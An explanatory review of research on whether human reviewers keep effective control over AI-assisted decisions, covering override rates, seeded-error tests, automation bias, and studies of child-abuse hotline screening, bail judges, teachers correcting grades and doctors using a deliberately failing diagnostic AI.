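# Evidence for whether humans still control AI systems' influence over decisions

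## What it means to control a decision that AI helps to make

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help with many decisions that a person formally makes. Software scores loan applications, marks suspicious areas on medical scans and ranks job candidates, and someone then approves, changes or ignores the result. Lawmakers and managers often count on that person to catch the software's mistakes. Researchers in psychology, law and computer science have developed several ways to test whether the person can do so.

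A loan officer at a bank reviews an application that includes pay slips, a credit history and an AI score indicating a high risk of default, and refuses the loan. The bank's rules give the officer *formal authority*, the recognised right to make or change a decision. *AI influence* is the difference the score makes to what the officer decides, compared with a different score or none. The score had no influence if the officer would have refused the loan regardless of it. But if a low-risk score would have led the officer to grant the loan, the score determined the decision, even though the officer had formal authority.

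A person can keep formal authority over a decision while an AI's influence over it grows. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) describes a lending algorithm that learns from a loan manager's past decisions. These show that he is unjustifiably lenient towards applicants of his own racial group, and the algorithm may offset this bias if it gives those applicants lower scores. The manager still accepts or rejects every application, but he may not know that the algorithm adjusts its scores in response to his past decisions. The aim in this example is benign, but the same method could serve a harmful one.

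*Oversight* means monitoring an AI system and stepping in when needed. An *override* is a human decision that departs from what the AI recommended or did. *Critique* means finding and stating what is wrong with an AI output, whether or not anything changes as a result. A *correction* is a change to the output, the decision or the system that removes the fault. Suppose a loan officer notices that the system has counted a repaid debt as unpaid. Noting the error in the file is critique. Granting the loan despite the low score is an override, and it corrects this one decision. The system will keep making the same mistake with other applicants until somebody repairs it, which loan officers usually cannot do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates real-time oversight, where a person changes single outputs, from systemic oversight, where developers watch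 many outputs together and retrain or redesign the system.

A human override does not always correct a mistake. In one of the lending scenarios in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a model rates an applicant as low risk but marks the prediction as uncertain, and the human lender denies the loan. When such overrides correlate with race or another protected characteristic, the affected applicants do worse than they would have under the model alone.

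*Effective control* is the practical ability to notice that a decision is going wrong and to change it while that still matters. An officer who finds the repaid debt a month after the applicant has lost the house can still criticize the decision accurately, but too late to change the outcome. Data-protection law makes a related distinction by requiring *meaningful human involvement*, which means that a person actually makes the decision rather than formally approving an automated one.

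### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the view that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk. They hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A person can lack any one of these while having the other three.

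*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much a person needs depends on the job. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, whereas a university admissions committee may only need to be able to disregard the software's ranking. A stop button that does not work gives no causal power, and neither does a "pseudo-option", Sterz and colleagues' term for a choice that only seems to affect the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes a real case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers had the formal authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because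 they feared scrutiny from above. In such an office, the category would stand even if the adviser knew the job seeker well, paid full attention and wanted to help.

*Epistemic access* means knowing well enough what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. A conscientious loan officer with full power to override the system lacks epistemic access if the screen shows a risk score but hides the facts behind it, because the officer has no way of knowing which decisions to reverse.

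*Self-control* means that the person can decide on any of the available actions and follow through. Exhaustion or boredom can destroy it. Sterz and colleagues imagine a job overseeing self-driving vehicles that is so uneventful that a normal person cannot help drifting off. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver, according to the investigation that the EDPS cites, was watching a television show on a phone. One could also attribute that failure to the driver's intentions, and real cases are often hard to classify as one or the other.

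Someone with *fitting intentions* wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to other people's interests while doing so. As an example of someone without them, Sterz and colleagues describe a racist who oversees an admissions system and has all the power, knowledge and self-command the job requires, but overwrites the high rankings of applicants of colour. Ordinary incentives can also weaken oversight, though less obviously. If staff must file a report each time they override the system but need not explain why they accept its output, some will let a doubtful output pass.

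The conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough. They also claim that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together what makes a person morally responsible for an outcome. If that is right, an organisation that appoints an overseer without power or information cannot fairly hold them responsible when harm follows.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong, can weaken several of the conditions at once. People affected by it stop looking for information because they rely on the machine's answer instead. More reliable systems make this worse, because it is rational to turn one's attention to other work when a system is nearly always right. If nothing bad happens for a while, this habit becomes what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".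 Experienced people are susceptible too. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Both beginners and veterans were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

The easiest evidence to collect about a human reviewer is the *override rate*, the share of AI recommendations that the reviewer does not follow. Most systems can log it automatically. The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The resulting override rate of 5% doesn't establish whether the officers were rubber-stamping the recommendations.

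Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong, and two reviewers each override 50 of them. The first reviewer picks 50 at random. Since one recommendation in ten is wrong, this reviewer on average fixes 5 errors and overturns 45 right answers. The second reviewer reads the files, fixes 45 errors and overturns 5 right answers.

| | Overrides | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Right decisions |
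|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Random reviewer | 50 | 5 | 45 | 860 |
| Careful reviewer | 50 | 45 | 5 | 940 |

Both reviewers have an override rate of 5%, but the random reviewer leaves the bank with 40 fewer correct decisions than it would have with no reviewer, while the careful one leaves it with 40 more. They differ in their *error detection rate*, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, which is 5% for the random reviewer and 45% for the careful one. This rate is not enough by itself, because someone who overrode all 1,000 recommendations would catch every error but make only 100 right decisions. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore requires measuring both how often people catch the AI's errors and how often they leave its correct output alone.

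*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this distinction by splitting the gap between a person's results and the best attainable results into two losses. *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and *discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases. A simplified version applies to the two reviewers if we assume that the files contain enough information to identify every error. The best possible total is then 1,000 correct decisions. A reviewer who may override only 50 times can reach at most 950, by using every override on an error, so both reviewers lose 50 decisions by overriding too seldom. The careful reviewer loses another 10 by overriding in the wrong cases, and the random reviewer loses another 90.

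The override rate has some use because it puts an upper limit on the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer can have caught. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the reviewer overrides 50, at least 50 errors have gone through, however skilled the reviewer. But calculating that limit requires finding out separately how often the AI is wrong.

### Why following good advice is not a loss of control

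The careful reviewer followed the AI 950 times, and the 895 times it was right are no cause for concern. A person who checks the file and reaches the same conclusion as the AI has not given up control. Deferring to a source with a better record can also be a sensible use of authority.

Always accepting an AI system's recommendation may be the best policy. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, describes a hypothetical diagnostic system that is right in 90% of cases, overseen by doctors who are right in 80%. If we also assume that every diagnosis is yes-or-no and that doctor and system err independently, they will disagree in 26 cases out of 100, with the system right in 18 and the doctor in 8. A doctor who overrides the system at every disagreement lowers accuracy from 90% to 80%. To improve on the system, the doctor has to recognise the disagreements in which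 the system is wrong, and feeling sure of the diagnosis may not be enough for that.

When a person agrees with good advice from an AI, their agreement doesn't show whether they checked it. Control depends on what they would have done if the advice had been bad, which can't be observed when the advice is correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on human reliance on AI and found that several counted how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer. Neither count shows whether people were right to do so.

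In 20 of the review's 22 experiments, people decided once alone and then again after seeing the AI's advice. This lets researchers check whether people switched when they were wrong at first and the AI was right, and whether they kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers cannot infer reliance when the first decision already matches the advice, and Guo and colleagues leave such cases out of their definition. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI's output better if they have first made up their own minds, so a two-step test may overstate how well an officer judges a score that they normally see together with the file.

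*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows how much a study's result can depend on whether it includes wrong advice. The paper analyzes 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, of which the AI answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. Seeing the AI's top two answers raised people's accuracy well above the unaided level on the 46 questions. On the other 76, it brought no meaningful gain, and people adopted the AI's incorrect answers more often than not. A study of only the first 46 would have found a clear benefit from AI assistance and missed these errors.

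### Seeded errors, randomised advice, review times and stops

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of checking oversight. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have been trained. An empirical test measures whether overseers detect bad outputs and override them correctly. Checklists are far cheaper than empirical tests, but they can certify oversight that does not work. Empirical results from one workplace may not carry over to another.

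A *seeded error* is a mistake that testers place in the AI's output to see whether the reviewer catches it. Because they know where the errors are, they can calculate an error detection rate without waiting for real failures. Airport security uses a similar method, Threat Image Projection, which inserts realistic but fictitious threats into X-ray images of baggage at unpredictable moments and gives screeners immediate feedback. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends injecting errors regularly and recording accuracy and speed, wherever testers can do so without harming anyone. *Human review*, from Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists a variant called "mystery shopping", in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information. All such tests cover only the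 faults somebody thought to plant, and a fake knife in a suitcase is easier to spot than a risk score that is ten points too high. A reviewer who spots a fault may also lack the power to have it corrected.

Many decisions have no agreed right answer, so experimenters cannot plant errors in the AI's advice. They can instead randomly assign the AI a preference between two defensible options, called an *assigned lean*, and compare the choices of people who receive each recommendation. If 70% choose option A when the AI recommends A, and 45% choose A when it recommends B, the *flip rate* is 25 percentage points. This measures the AI's influence directly, and because the lean is random, its direction carries no information about which option is better. However, the flip rate is an average over a group, so it cannot establish whether the advice swayed a particular officer on a particular application.

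An AI's advice also depends on how it was designed. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, ran an experiment with 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany, who made lending and hiring decisions. Some saw recommendations from an AI built to be fair, some from an AI without that safeguard, and others saw none. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the professionals were just as likely to follow either AI. The fair system reduced gender bias without eliminating it. Because the experiment included both systems, it could show that the fairness of the outcome depended partly on which one the bank or employer had installed, and that human review did little to even out the difference.

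Review times are easy to log, but they are better evidence against control than for it. If a loan file takes ten minutes to read and the officer approves it in twenty seconds, the officer has not read it. A ten-minute review doesn't prove careful reading, because the officer may have spent the time on a phone call. The time needed also depends on the task. The EDPS notes that confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether that person is committing an offence. When review times are averaged, a few very long reviews can hide hundreds of instant approvals.

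*Stop authority* is the power of a named person or body to halt an AI system, not only to advise halting it. The EDPS checklist calls for "stop-the-line" authority that operators can use without fear of reprisal. A job description can establish that someone formally has this authority. An actual stop, in a drill or a real incident, is much better evidence because it shows that the mechanism works and that the organisation tolerates the interruption. It does not show that the same person would notice the next fault in time. A long period without a stop is harder to interpret, since perhaps nothing went wrong.

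A halt is also practical only if the work can continue another way. The ICO suggests a fallback, such as a return to manual processing, and the EDPS checklist asks organisations to test periodically how well operators decide without the system. The test is worth repeating because, according to Gaube and colleagues, people who rely on an AI get less practice and can lose the expertise they need to oversee it.

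## Child-protection workers and judges who can overrule a risk score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault showed wrong risk scores to staff on a child-abuse hotline. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the county's records to find out how the staff responded. Testers usually have to plant errors to measure how many of an AI system's errors a reviewer catches, but doing that on a child-abuse hotline would be unethical because a score that is too low might leave a child in danger.

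### A hotline that displayed wrong scores

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which sends a social worker to visit the family, or to screen it out. Call workers in Allegheny County make more than 80 of these decisions a day (Allegheny County, 2024). Workers can look up hundreds of facts about the people involved, such as earlier contact with child services or a criminal record, but they struggle to weigh so many facts systematically. In August 2016 the county began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which summarises the data in a single risk score.

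The tool uses two statistical models, which its developers trained on reports from 2010 to 2014. For each child in a new report, one model estimates the probability that the authorities will later remove the child from home, and the other estimates the probability that someone will report the child again. The tool converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score that either model gives to any child in the report. If any child's removal score is 18 or higher, the screen also shows the label "mandatory screen-in". A worker can screen out such a report only with a supervisor's approval.

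The fault was in the database queries that fed the models. Some wrongly returned zero, so a family with a history of contact with child services could look like one with none. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared this *assessed score* with the *shown score* that the worker had seen. The two were usually equal or close, but in some cases they differed by more than ten points. Some of the mismatches in the data arose only because the facts on file about a family change as a case develops. The assessed score is itself a prediction, so a "wrong" shown score in this study is one that differs from what the models should have produced, whether or not either score was right about the child.

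The analysis covered 11,802 reports, excluding those the law required the county to investigate. Workers paid attention to the tool. After its introduction, they screened in more of the reports with high scores. Among reports with an assessed removal score of at least 18, the share they screened in rose from 58% to 71%. The share of all reports they screened in stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many as its resources allow.

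Workers also overrode the tool often. They screened in 66% of the reports labelled mandatory, an override rate of 34%, even though every override needed a supervisor's approval. When the label appeared only because of the fault, the override rate was 43%. Most of that 43% can't count as error detection, because workers rejected about a third of all mandatory labels anyway. A better measure is the difference in override rates between wrong and correct labels, which was at least nine percentage points.

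The evidence is clearer for scores that were too low. Among reports with a shown score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose assessed score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They were about as likely to screen in a report that should have carried the mandatory label whatever score they saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. The social workers who visited the families tended to agree with them. In the same range, these social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated reports whose score had been too low and for 15% of the others. The screening workers did less well with scores that were too high, treating them much like correct ones except at the top of the scale.

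The workers may not have noticed that the scores were wrong. Someone who listens to the caller, reads the file and gives the score little weight will also depart from wrong scores more often than from right ones. The call workers could do this because they still had access to the underlying records, which held the correct information, and because they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had shown the data behind each score. Instead, they corrected individual decisions while the tool kept producing wrong scores.

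These early results cover the tool's first 17 months, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job after the tool's introduction would do as well. A second version replaced the first in December 2018 (Allegheny County, *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*, 2019). In October 2026 the county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still described the score as part of call screening. In 2022 the Associated Press raised concerns about the tool's reliability and its effect on racial disparities, and the county replied that the article was inaccurate on several points. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that the tool narrowed the gap between Black and white children in screening decisions and in removals from home.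 Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan were on the team that developed the tool. The finding concerns fairness, so it does not settle whether workers who have always had a score would still go against a wrong one.

### Bail decisions and the outcomes nobody sees

De-Arteaga and colleagues could compare each score that workers saw with a corrected one. Researchers studying bail have no such benchmark, because they can observe how a defendant behaves on release only if a court grants it.

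In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at the first hearing after an arrest can demand cash bail or release the person on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. If someone on a signature bond skips court or commits a crime, the judge's mistake is on record. If the judge demands cash bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved on a signature bond, so an unnecessary demand can't be distinguished from a necessary one. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*.

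D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the same problem while consulting for a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer granted a loan that the AI system would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right, but when the officer refused a loan that the system would have granted, there was no repayment record to check.

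Anyone who audits judges' overrides from court records can therefore identify mistaken releases against a recommendation of cash bail, but not unnecessary demands for cash bail against a recommendation of release, however many there were.

### The Dane County trial

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses a randomised trial to avoid part of this problem. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that scores the risk that an arrestee will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses the person's age and criminal history, but not race or gender. A second formula uses these scores to recommend signature bond or cash bail. During the two-and-a-half-year trial, judges received the assessment for half of the eligible defendants. The county supplied it for all eligible defendants from January 2020,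 according to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). The analysis uses interim data on 1,891 first arrests, from about 40% of the cases in the trial.

Random assignment helps because it makes the two groups of arrestees alike. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the same unknown number in each would behave well on a signature bond. The judge gives signature bonds to 600 of these people without the assessment and to 620 with it. We don't know how many of the rest of them received cash bail unnecessarily, but the number must be 20 lower in the group with the assessment, because both groups have the same number of people who would behave well.

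Let *G* be the share of arrestees who would behave well, and *R* the share who would behave well and receive a signature bond. The share who receive cash bail unnecessarily is then *G* − *R*. *G* is the only quantity researchers cannot observe, and it cancels when they subtract one group's figure from the other's. They can therefore measure how much the assessment changes that share without knowing its size. They can see the opposite error, a signature bond followed by misconduct, in the records.

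The method assumes that arrestees behave the same whether or not the judge has seen an assessment, and that an assessment in one case does not affect decisions in others. The second assumption is open to some doubt, because a judge who learns from the assessments how to weigh a criminal record may do the same in cases without an assessment. The comparison would then understate the difference between the two groups. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed only first arrests to make this assumption more credible, and they cite earlier evidence consistent with it.

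The counts in the paper give these rates:

| | Judge without the assessment | Judge with the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Formula recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge demanded cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge's decision differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The judge agreed with the formula in about 70% of cases without having seen its recommendation. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, to about three quarters of cases. An auditor who had only the second figure might think that the formula determined all of those decisions, when the judge would have made most of them anyway. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, likewise concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

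The assessment did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error: a signature bond for someone who then misbehaved, and cash bail for someone who would have behaved well without it. They compared the judge's decisions with and without the assessment, separately for missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. They found no significant difference in total errors or in either kind of error for any of the three.

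The trial had no group in which the formula decided alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how it would compare with the judge. If the judge gave a signature bond, the outcome is on record whatever the formula recommended. If both favoured cash bail, the comparison is unaffected. The uncertainty comes from the people for whom the formula recommended a signature bond but the judge demanded cash bail, who made up 89 of the 943 cases without the assessment. The researchers calculated one end of the range by assuming that all of these people would have misbehaved on a signature bond, and the other by assuming that none would have. Data from the other half of the trial narrow the range.

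Even with this uncertainty, the formula alone would have demanded unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge did. There was no clear difference in how often each would have released someone who then misbehaved. Whether the formula is worse overall depends on how bad one thinks each error is. For missed court dates, the judge does better if one considers an unnecessary bail demand at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime the threshold is 0.35, so the judge does better even if one considers a violent offence after release almost three times as bad as an unnecessary bail demand. Below these thresholds the data are inconclusive. The formula did not clearly do better at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

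Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the formula's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between the two options. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge and would have demanded unnecessary bail more often. That test used one prompt and a model that is now old, so it is weak evidence about current systems. They present the whole analysis as an illustration of their method, not as the final result of the trial.

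### Overruling an algorithm and doing worse

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The data come from one US city and begin in October 2016, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

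Angelova and colleagues had no randomised trial, so they used differences between judges to estimate the outcomes they couldn't observe. If cases reach judges more or less by chance, each judge gets a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release more of them than others. The defendants a lenient judge releases then provide information about similar defendants a strict judge would have detained. This approach requires more assumptions than a trial, most importantly that the judges' cases are comparable.

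The two bail studies do not directly contradict each other, because they concern different courts and assess different things. Angelova and colleagues assess only the overrides and look at misconduct among the people released. Ben-Michael and colleagues assess all decisions in their Dane County analysis and also count unnecessary cash bail as an error. If judges differ as widely as Angelova and colleagues found, a result from one county may not hold in another.

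A judge who can overrule an algorithm may never use that power, or may use it often and badly. Court rules establish the power, and a log of decisions shows how often judges use it. Finding out whether they use it well requires following up the outcomes and estimating the ones the court never sees. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied resembled the random reviewer in the earlier lending example.

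Whether judges overrule a risk score also depends on the consequences they may face for a decision. A second study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, and Albright suggests that a recommendation may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge might, for instance, expect less blame for a release that the algorithm had recommended. Allegheny County openly made it harder to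 overrule the score, but only in one direction. A worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave a high-scoring family alone but not to investigate a low-scoring one.

### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

Hotline workers and judges may fail to correct a score because they lack time or information. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether teachers correct a grade when the error is easy to see. They showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece one piece of student work that already had a grade of 5 out of 10. A list stated which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the right grade. The work deserved an 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and a 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. The researchers told a random half of the teachers that the 5 came from a colleague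 and the rest that it came from an AI grading system, then asked all of them what grade they would give.

They measured how far that grade was from the deserved one. When the 5 was too harsh and supposedly came from a colleague, the average distance was 1.39 points. The AI label increased this distance by about 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjustment for differences between the teachers. Teachers therefore corrected an unfairly low grade less when they thought an AI had given it. When the 5 was too lenient, the distance was 1.94 points with the colleague label and 1.82 with the AI label. That difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

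Teachers were worse at correcting lenient grades than harsh ones, since the remaining error was larger for lenient grades under both labels. The AI label mattered only when the grade was too harsh.

The paper's explanation for the effect is less certain than the effect. Using a statistical analysis, Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the extra deference to teachers' belief that the AI was a capable grader. But on average, teachers rated the human grader as more capable in both versions, and they gave these ratings after choosing a grade. The effect appeared stronger among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although Goulas and colleagues urge caution about some of these comparisons.

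The case was invented, so teachers may have taken less care than they would with a real student's grade. Real grading is also harder, because nobody supplies a list of which answers are correct. Still, these teachers could enter any grade without asking anyone, and they had the information they needed. On average they removed only about half of a three-point error when the grade was too harsh, and less when it was too lenient.

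The direction of an error mattered in other settings too, though not always in the same way. Allegheny's call workers compensated more reliably for risk scores that were too low than for those that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland courts, where human errors had distorted some sentencing recommendations. Judges there tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly light for violent offences, but to discount those that were mistakenly severe. A test that plants errors in only one direction could therefore make a reviewer look much better or worse than they are.

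### Overrides that serve other aims

All of these studies judge decisions against a prediction or a benchmark, but a person who overrides a score may have other aims, so a decision that increases misconduct may still be right. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that risk was only one consideration in screening the reports in their data, alongside what the caller said, the resources available and any recent investigation of the family. A worker can believe a high score and still screen out the report because a colleague visited the family last week. Similarly, a judge might release a defendant with a high risk score because detention would leave three children without a carer.

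The measure in the Dane County trial also covers only how a person would behave on a signature bond, not whether cash bail would change that behaviour. If someone would commit a crime either way, the measure counts cash bail as the correct decision even though it would not prevent the crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that identifying the misconduct cash bail would prevent requires stronger assumptions. They also exclude other conditions a judge can impose, such as drug testing or an order to stay away from someone.

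The argument that judges override risk scores to serve other aims is weaker for bail than for some other decisions. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* contrasts bail with sentencing, where judges have several aims that are hard to measure, such as balancing retribution and mercy. It also describes bail judges as mostly untrained people who decide on the spot with little information, which makes them prone to inaccurate stereotypes. An override that looks random when judged by risk alone may still serve another lawful purpose, but a judge who defends it that way should be able to name the purpose, and it cannot be winning re-election.

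Other aims cannot explain the effect of the AI label on the Greek teachers, because the researchers assigned the labels at random. Some teachers did have such aims. One asked how to grade a child from Egypt who would be "married off at 12" if held back a year, but concerns like this should have been about equally common in both groups. A comparison between judges and an algorithm has no such safeguard. Angelova and colleagues measured how well judges predict misconduct, and how much their finding counts against the judges depends on what else the law allows judges to consider.

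## Doctors working with an AI that was made to fail

Researchers can establish the right answer more easily for a diagnosis than for a bail decision. Experts can agree in advance whether a recording contains a heart murmur, and a doctor has no competing aim that would justify missing it. Researchers can also use old recordings and invented patients, so that errors planted in the AI's output don't harm anyone.

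### Forty heart sounds

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 German-speaking physicians, including some final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI system gave an answer for each recording. The researchers said the system had reached 96% accuracy in validation, but they had edited its answers by hand so that it got worse in steps. Each block of ten recordings contained five normal and five abnormal sounds.

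| Block | AI answers correct | Normal sounds called abnormal | Abnormal sounds called normal | Doctors' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 | 81% |
| 2 | 60% | 3 | 1 | above 60%, below the unaided level |
| 3 | 50% | 3 | 2 | above 50%, below the unaided level |
| 4 | 0% | 5 | 5 | 58% |

In the third block, the AI labeled three of the five normal sounds and three of the five abnormal ones as abnormal, so its answers carried no information. In the last block, the researchers added another clue that something was wrong by taking the sound and the picture of it from different recordings.

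A random half of the doctors saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The other half listened first, gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it. They then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Their first diagnoses show how well doctors did on the same recordings without help.

In the first block, doctors with the AI did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the later blocks, their diagnoses were better than the AI's, so they overrode some of its mistakes, but worse than the unaided diagnoses. The unaided diagnoses did not become significantly less accurate from block to block, so the recordings had not become harder and the doctors could still do the task.

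The AI was wrong on every yes-or-no question in the last block, so doctors were right exactly when they disagreed with it, and their accuracy equals their error detection rate. Those who saw the AI's answer first caught 65% of the errors. Those who judged first caught 52%, about what they would have caught by guessing. The second group's accuracy fell below its own unaided level, which could only happen if doctors gave up correct diagnoses after seeing the AI's answer.

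Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that judging first would help. The two groups' results diverged significantly over the four blocks, but chance could plausibly account for the gap of 12.5 percentage points in the last block. Each group had 24 doctors with widely scattered scores, so the gap has a standard error of about 7 points. The trial gives good reason to doubt that judging first helped these doctors, but much weaker reason to think that it harmed them.

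Few doctors realised that the system was failing. Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned a decline in reliability unprompted. When the researchers asked explicitly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said it had. Average trust in the system, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 while the system went from nearly always right to always wrong. Many doctors therefore corrected individual answers without recognising a general fault, as the hotline workers in Allegheny County may have done. Those corrections protect some patients, but doctors who believe a system is working have no reason to switch it off or report it.

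### Why judging first should help

The case for judging first rests on *anchoring*, people's tendency to keep their later judgements close to the first answer they see. A doctor who knows the AI has called a heart abnormal may listen for a murmur and find one. A doctor who has to decide first must examine the evidence and form their own hypothesis, and can then use the AI's answer as a second opinion. Psychologists call this kind of measure *cognitive forcing*. It requires no change to the AI and leaves a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the advice.

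The doctors' confidence ratings may explain why it failed with the heart sounds. Doctors who judged first became less confident in their unaided diagnoses from block to block, although those diagnoses did not become less accurate. Their confidence had dropped significantly by the third block, but their trust in the AI did not drop significantly until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that doctors who kept disagreeing with a supposedly 96% accurate system came to doubt themselves instead of the system.

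Giving way would have been reasonable if the stated accuracy had been true, because the AI would have been right in most disagreements. But there would also have been fewer disagreements. A doctor who is right about 75% of recordings unaided, and who errs independently of an AI that is right about 96%, would disagree with it on about three recordings in ten. If the AI were always wrong, the doctor would disagree with it on seven or eight in ten. A doctor who counted disagreements could have worked out that something had changed, even without learning the correct answers. Doctors who judge each case separately don't keep such a count, but software could.

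Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

### Other trials of judging first

Veterinary radiologists behaved quite differently from the doctors in the heart-sound trial. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 of them check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight had to record their own before seeing the AI's. Those eight then changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed.

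Radiologists who saw the AI's flags before judging still agreed with them more often (71% of answers) than those who judged first (65%). On findings where experts usually agree, the radiologists who judged first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). Since the AI was right far more often than wrong, these effects nearly cancelled out. Overall accuracy was 90% for those who judged first and 91% for the others, while the AI alone reached 94%. The groups were too small to detect differences of this size reliably. For findings that need immediate care, judging first had almost no effect on how often radiologists agreed with a flag, perhaps because they looked harder at those findings anyway.

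Making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice did help in an experiment described in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, in which physicians reasoned aloud as they worked. Physicians who received the advice after an initial diagnosis were the most accurate, followed by those who received it together with the case, and then those without AI. The physicians who diagnosed first also processed the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling right advice from wrong. However, reasoning aloud may have made physicians more careful than they would be in a busy clinic, which might have increased the benefit.

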